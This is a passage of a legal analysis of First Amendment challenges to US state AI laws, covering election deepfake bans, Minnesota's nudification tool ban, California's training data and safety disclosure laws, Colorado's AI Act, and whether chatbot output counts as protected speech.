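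Park applied strict scrutiny because Act 191 singled out speech about candidates and ballot issues and exempted broadcasters and online services but not ordinary people. She did not need to find viewpoint discrimination, so a state cannot save this kind of law just by making it apply to both sides. Act 191 was less one-sided than AB 2839 because it could cover a flattering fake that risked changing votes, but that also put more political speech at risk.

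Calvert (2026) explains in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* that Park permanently enjoined the law in a final decision of the trial court. The defendants were the attorney general, members of the Campaign Spending Commission and Honolulu's prosecutor. Act 191 also let candidates and voter groups sue. An injunction against officials does not directly stop those private lawsuits, although anyone who brought one would have to overcome Park's reasoning.

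A judge ruled against Montana's election deepfake law in September 2026.

Minnesota's 2023 law has fared better so far. It criminalizes spreading a realistic deepfake without the depicted person's consent in order to hurt a candidate or influence an election. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, sued in 2024, and a federal judge denied them a preliminary injunction in January 2025. Kohls lacked standing because he labeled his videos as parody, so the law probably did not cover them. In his California case, the state had not disputed his standing. Franson had waited more than a year to sue, which undercut her claim that she urgently needed protection.

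X Corp. later brought its own case against the Minnesota law. Courts have based their rulings in both suits, *Kohls v. Ellison* and *X Corp. v. Ellison*, on delay and standing, so Minnesota's success in them is not evidence that its law satisfies the First Amendment.

### Could a narrower election law survive?

The New Hampshire robocall is the states' best example because it used a fake voice to keep people from voting. It also shows that existing remedies are uncertain, since the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

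A law aimed at that kind of call would have a good chance in court. Mendez suggested limiting AB 2839 to false speech that actually interferes with voting, or to demonstrable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote. The Supreme Court said in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures. Such a law would rarely threaten parody, and a court could check the claim against the official election rules.

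A fake recording of a candidate confessing to bribery, released the night before the election, is a harder case. The candidate can deny it, but many people will vote before they hear the denial, and a defamation award two years later does not change the result. In his 2024 order, Mendez quotes the classic statement that the remedy for falsehood is more speech "if there be time" to expose it. A state could write a law for cases where there is no time, covering only the last few days before a vote, requiring proof that the speaker intended to deceive, and allowing only the depicted candidate to sue. Such a law would answer several of Mendez's objections, but it would still be a content-based restriction on political speech, and the state would need evidence that corrections come too late.

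A milder 2024 Arizona law lets a candidate ask a court to declare that a recording is a digital impersonation, and the candidate can then publicize the court's finding. Public figures generally cannot get damages or an order to take the recording down. This remedy is close to the counterspeech that Mendez preferred, and it leaves the satirist's video online, although defending a lawsuit over a joke would still be a burden.

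It is unclear whether a labeling requirement would survive a First Amendment challenge. In 2024 Judge Mendez wrote that a sufficiently narrow one might pass. In 2025 he declined to uphold California's rule with only its text-size requirement removed, because the state would then have been requiring labels on satire but not on more harmful deceptions. A state could avoid that problem by requiring a small label on every realistic election deepfake. But that rule would still face strict scrutiny, which he held applies to compelled speech outside advertising even when it only discloses facts.

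All of these options depend on the reasoning of trial judges, whose decisions do not bind other courts.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

The case for regulating fake nude images of private people is different because more speech is a poor remedy. An image can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. It also usually contributes nothing to public debate. Courts have upheld some laws on this basis. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the state's ban on sharing private sexual images without consent passed strict scrutiny.

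Minnesota's HF 1606, which took effect on August 1, 2026, bans AI tools that generate a realistic "intimate part" that was not in the original image, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch. Because the law targets the tools and not just the people who share the images, it can help a victim before anyone posts an image.

xAI sued on July 27 in *xAI v. Ellison*, arguing that the ban is a content-based restriction on speech and is overbroad, meaning that it covers too much protected expression relative to its legitimate uses. The definition looks at what the image shows. On that wording, the ban could reach an adult who alters a photograph of themselves, an artist working with a consenting model, or a realistic satire of a politician as the emperor with no clothes. The size of the penalty matters too, since a company with a general-purpose image generator might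 block many lawful images to avoid one violation. xAI could also point to less restrictive laws, such as the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which punishes people who publish fake intimate images without consent.

Minnesota can answer that consensual and satirical uses are rare compared with abusive ones. Under *Moody*, a few invalid applications do not defeat the whole law. Minnesota's position is strongest for images of children. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, which hears appeals from Minnesota, applied strict scrutiny to a federal ban on sexual images made by adding a real child's face to an adult's body, and upheld the conviction because of the harm to the child. A ban on tools that also covers images of adults is harder to defend, but an exception for consent would make it much safer.

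The trial court did not decide any of these questions. On July 31 it denied xAI a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until the court can hold a hearing. xAI had requested it only three days before the law took effect, nearly three months after the governor signed it. On September 4 the court also denied a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the same delay. It found no irreparable harm and concluded that the balance of harms and the public interest "steeply" favored the state. It did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim.

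Both that omission and the finding of no irreparable harm are unusual in a speech case. xAI appealed the same day, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit temporarily blocked the ban with an injunction. Judges ordinarily consider whether the challenger is likely to succeed before issuing such an order, so the injunction is encouraging for xAI, but it does not decide that the ban is unconstitutional. Minnesota has asked the trial court to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI lacks standing and that the law is valid. The court put that request on hold in September.

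## May a state tell AI developers what to disclose and how their systems must behave?

A state can probably make AI developers publish plain facts about their own products, although the leading case is still on appeal. A state has less freedom to make them assess contested subjects. Rules on how an AI system must behave are harder to judge, because courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech.

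### Two tests for mandatory disclosures

A law that dictates what a company must publish is content-based, so it normally faces strict scrutiny unless the state can show that the disclosure is commercial speech. The usual example of commercial speech is an advertisement, which proposes a transaction. Mandatory reports fit that definition poorly, since companies write them to obey the law, not to sell anything. The Ninth Circuit therefore also treats disclosures as commercial speech when they inform people about an actual or potential transaction. Judge Koh's opinion in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) applied this broader definition to price reports Oregon requires from drug makers.

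Commercial disclosures face one of two tests, and *Zauderer* is the more lenient. As Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, the disclosure must be purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial state interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. The other test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. It is a form of intermediate scrutiny with four steps:

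1. The speech must concern lawful activity and not be misleading, or it gets no protection.
2. The state's interest must be substantial.
3. The law must directly advance that interest.
4. The law must not be more extensive than necessary.

The first step matters little for a mandatory disclosure, because the state itself has chosen the topic. Most disputes concern the last two.

Courts have struggled with the word "uncontroversial" in the *Zauderer* test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to California's requirement that crisis pregnancy centers provide notices about abortion and other services. The Ninth Circuit later upheld a city's notice about cell phone radiation because it did not make retailers take sides in a heated political dispute. But courts have blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate, where scientists disagreed. Some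 judges would confine *Zauderer* to laws that prevent deception. If their view prevails, even a factual disclosure about an AI model would have to pass *Central Hudson*.

### *xAI v. Bonta* and the training data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It lists twelve topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
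- how the data serves the system's purpose;
- the approximate number of data points;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought, licensed or cleaned the data;
- when the developer collected it.

The law has applied since January 1, 2026, to systems released or substantially changed since 2022, even free ones, and it has no exemption for small companies. It sets no penalty of its own. A legislative analysis expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

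xAI sued three days before the law took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," as Bloomberg Law reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It made three constitutional claims: that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. It also argued that California wanted to influence what Grok, its chatbot, says by exposing the data behind it.

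On March 4, 2026, federal Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California denied a preliminary injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For instance, a user might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. The language about biased data that xAI quoted came from a labor group that supported the bill, and the statute does not specify what developers' models should say.

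Bernal then applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is stricter than the *Zauderer* test xAI itself had proposed at this stage, because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought it implausible that no consumer could use the summaries. Still, he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits," though not a likelihood. Later evidence might show that high-level summaries do little for consumers, or that California requires more than it needs. He added that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest.

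This reasoning gives xAI an argument on appeal. Under *Central Hudson* the state must justify the law, and in speech cases the government generally bears that burden even at the preliminary injunction stage. Bernal mostly held the thin record against xAI. He had some reason to, because xAI brought an as-applied challenge but relied on what he called "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

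On appeal, xAI is asking the court to apply strict scrutiny. It says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. The summary xAI has already posted lists only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, which makes the trade secret claim harder to believe. But the state could still decide that the summary is too general.

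Outside groups have mostly debated how closely the law is tied to commerce. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, compares the summary to an ingredient label and asks the court to apply *Zauderer*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that also favors relaxed review, because accurate product information helps people as consumers and citizens. The ingredient label analogy works well for someone choosing a chatbot but less well for an illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained on their drawings. The illustrator may not want to buy the product, so California's case is safer if it rests on the summary's value to users.

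The Ninth Circuit heard argument about the injunction on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reported that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused his proceedings until the appeal is over.

### When a report asks for an opinion

The precedent most useful to xAI is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned an earlier California law, AB 587. The law required social media companies to tell the state how their terms of service defined and addressed categories including hate speech, extremism and disinformation. They also had to provide statistics on the posts they flagged in each category, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The trial court upheld the law under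 *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the reports were not commercial speech and that requiring them probably failed strict scrutiny. In a passage quoted by the think tank AEI, the court objected that a platform had to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State."

The panel suggested that California could still require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. It objected to AB 587 because the law made companies describe their policies using categories that the state had chosen and that people argue about bitterly. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the size, source and age of datasets, and few people have political views on those. Its requirement to disclose whether a dataset contains copyrighted material is closer to what the panel objected to, because that can be a hard legal question and AI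 companies are fighting lawsuits over their use of such material. But a developer can say that a work is under copyright without conceding that training on it was illegal.

*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided nine days before the xAI argument, helps California more. Business groups challenged two California climate disclosure laws, and the Ninth Circuit distinguished factual reports from predictions. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It classed these figures as commercial speech because they are factual and matter to investors. It found that the requirement probably passes intermediate scrutiny, so it did not need to decide whether *Zauderer* applies.

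The companies won on two other requirements. One was to report Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers, customers and other third parties. The court considered these emissions too remote from a company's own operations and transactions for reporting them to count as commercial speech. The other, SB 261, required companies to report the financial risks they face from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) says the court objected to making companies predict future legislation, lawsuits and reputational harm, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. Both requirements probably fail strict scrutiny. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, one judge partly dissented, and further review was likely.

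A summary of training data resembles the emissions figures that survived, since it describes what a developer used to build its own product. A published Ninth Circuit opinion ordinarily binds later panels, so the judges in xAI's case would need a reason to treat the summary differently. They might find one in the evidence, because California defended emissions reporting with studies that found reductions of about 7% to 8% where such reporting was mandatory, and Bernal had no comparable evidence that training data summaries help users. The climate panel also rejected the state's claim that it was preventing misleading speech, because the record did not support that claim. To defend AB 2013 as a protection against deception, California will have to show that AI companies have misled people about their data.

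### Safety reports under SB 53

SB 53 could be harder to defend than AB 2013 because it requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A company would argue that such an assessment resembles the predictions required by SB 261. It could also cite the Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which required online services to report how their products might expose children to harmful content and how they would reduce the risk. The court blocked that requirement under strict scrutiny because it made businesses "opine on" the risk.

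California would have two good replies. SB 53 concerns dangers from the developer's own product, whereas SB 261 dealt with the effects of climate change on a business. SB 53 also lets developers describe the methods they have chosen, and *X Corp.* suggested that a state may ask companies for their existing policies. The state's weak point is the link between the disclosures and a transaction. Someone paying for a chatbot may care whether it gives reliable answers, but a catastrophic cyberattack would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developer.

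A court could therefore treat parts of SB 53 differently. Test results, or the fact that an outside evaluator took part, resemble the emissions figures. An estimate of how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon is closer to the climate-risk reports that SB 261 requires. If a court blocked only the estimates, it would have to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without them. The climate panel sent the same question about SB 253 back to the trial court.

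In the climate ruling, the court reasoned that California could cut emissions by regulating them directly and did not need SB 261's reports for that purpose. By the same logic, a state might find it easier to require a safety test than to require a company to publish its opinion of the danger, though many developers would probably rather publish the opinion.

New York's RAISE Act imposes duties similar to SB 53's, but a challenge there would go to the Second Circuit, which does not have to follow the Ninth.

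### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's original AI Act went beyond disclosure by requiring developers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination by "high-risk" systems, those that make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. In *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI argued that this duty dictated a model's viewpoint, because xAI would have to change Grok's answers to suit the state's idea of fairness. The act's definition of discrimination gave this argument some support, because it made an exception for using AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. In xAI's view, the state had written one side of a political argument into law.

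The main reply is that the act regulated conduct. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a computer program makes the choice. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a speech regulation. A score that ranks job applicants is similarly part of the hiring decision. The diversity exception may raise a question of equal treatment, as the Justice Department claimed, but it does not by itself turn a hiring rule into a speech rule.

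This reply is less convincing for a general chatbot. The act ordinarily excluded chatbots that answer questions from its high-risk category, but only if their terms of use prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. That condition concerned what a chatbot may say, even when nobody was using it for hiring or lending. xAI could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its antidiscrimination law to make a web designer create wedding websites with messages she opposed. But both sides there agreed that the websites were expressive, and xAI would have to prove that its model was too. No court ruled on any of this before Colorado rewrote the act.

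### Is AI output speech?

An AI model has no constitutional rights, so the case for protecting its output has to rest on the rights of people. One argument relies on the rights of the audience. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on mail containing foreign communist propaganda because Americans had a right to receive it, without asking whether the foreign senders had rights. A user who asks a chatbot about abortion or a war has a similar interest in getting an answer the government has not censored. The other relies on the rights of the developer, who chooses training data, writes instructions and rewards some answers over others. On this view, a model resembles the curated feeds in *Moody*. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, made both arguments in 2026.

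Scholars who disagree say that AI outputs are nobody's speech. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a particular answer is not the developer's message, because developers build models that can produce almost any answer and usually don't know what that answer will be. On his account, it isn't the user's speech either, because the user doesn't know the answer in advance and doesn't express an idea by receiving it.

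That objection is strong against the claim that every sentence a model produces is the developer's speech, but weaker when a company has deliberately trained the model to refuse a request or take a certain tone. It also does not fully answer the argument about listeners, because a law that barred chatbots from criticizing the governor would interfere with what citizens can learn, whoever the speaker is. A court could protect output from such a law without applying strict scrutiny to every safety rule. For example, it could still let a state regulate a flawed credit score.

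*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the best-known decision on whether a chatbot's output is speech, and people often overstate it. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, to dismiss the case under the First Amendment. Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify. She let most of the claims proceed.

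Conway found only that the company had not yet shown that AI output is protected. She could have returned to the question with more evidence, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before she did. The case was a private suit over a death, and no state AI law was at issue. An appeals court could address the question in *xAI v. Ellison*, a case about fake nude images.

### Design rules for platforms

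The closest evidence on rules about how a product must behave comes from challenges to social media and children's online safety laws. These laws cover online platforms, not AI developers, and platforms mostly arrange other people's posts. NetChoice, which has brought many of the challenges, does not appear to have sued over a law written for chatbots.

NetChoice won a preliminary injunction against Arkansas's Act 901, which makes social media companies liable for designs, algorithms or features that they should know cause a user to develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform, among other harms. Companies would find this standard hard to apply, because the same feed may harm one teenager but not another, and the harm may come from what a post says. A chatbot developer could raise the same objections to a similar law, but the state would have a better answer,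 because the harmful words would come from the company's own product rather than from another user.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the state's children's code in 2025 (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction*), but the Ninth Circuit partly reversed that order in March 2026. The split result fits the approach that *Moody* requires for facial challenges.

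Meta, TikTok and Google each sued over California's limits on personalized feeds for minors after NetChoice's challenge to the limits failed. Judge Davila denied all three companies preliminary injunctions in August 2026 (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). He ruled that the addictive design of their feeds was not protected speech, according to *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* by EPIC, which had filed a brief in the case. In November the three companies also sued over AB 1709, a newer California law that bars addictive feeds and other addictive features for minors.

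Davila's ruling would be most useful to a state that regulates how a chatbot keeps people using it. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. This rule applies whatever the conversation is about, though a company might still call the reminder compelled speech. The law also requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide. That duty depends on what the chatbot says, so a challenge to it would be more likely to require a court to decide whether the output is speech.
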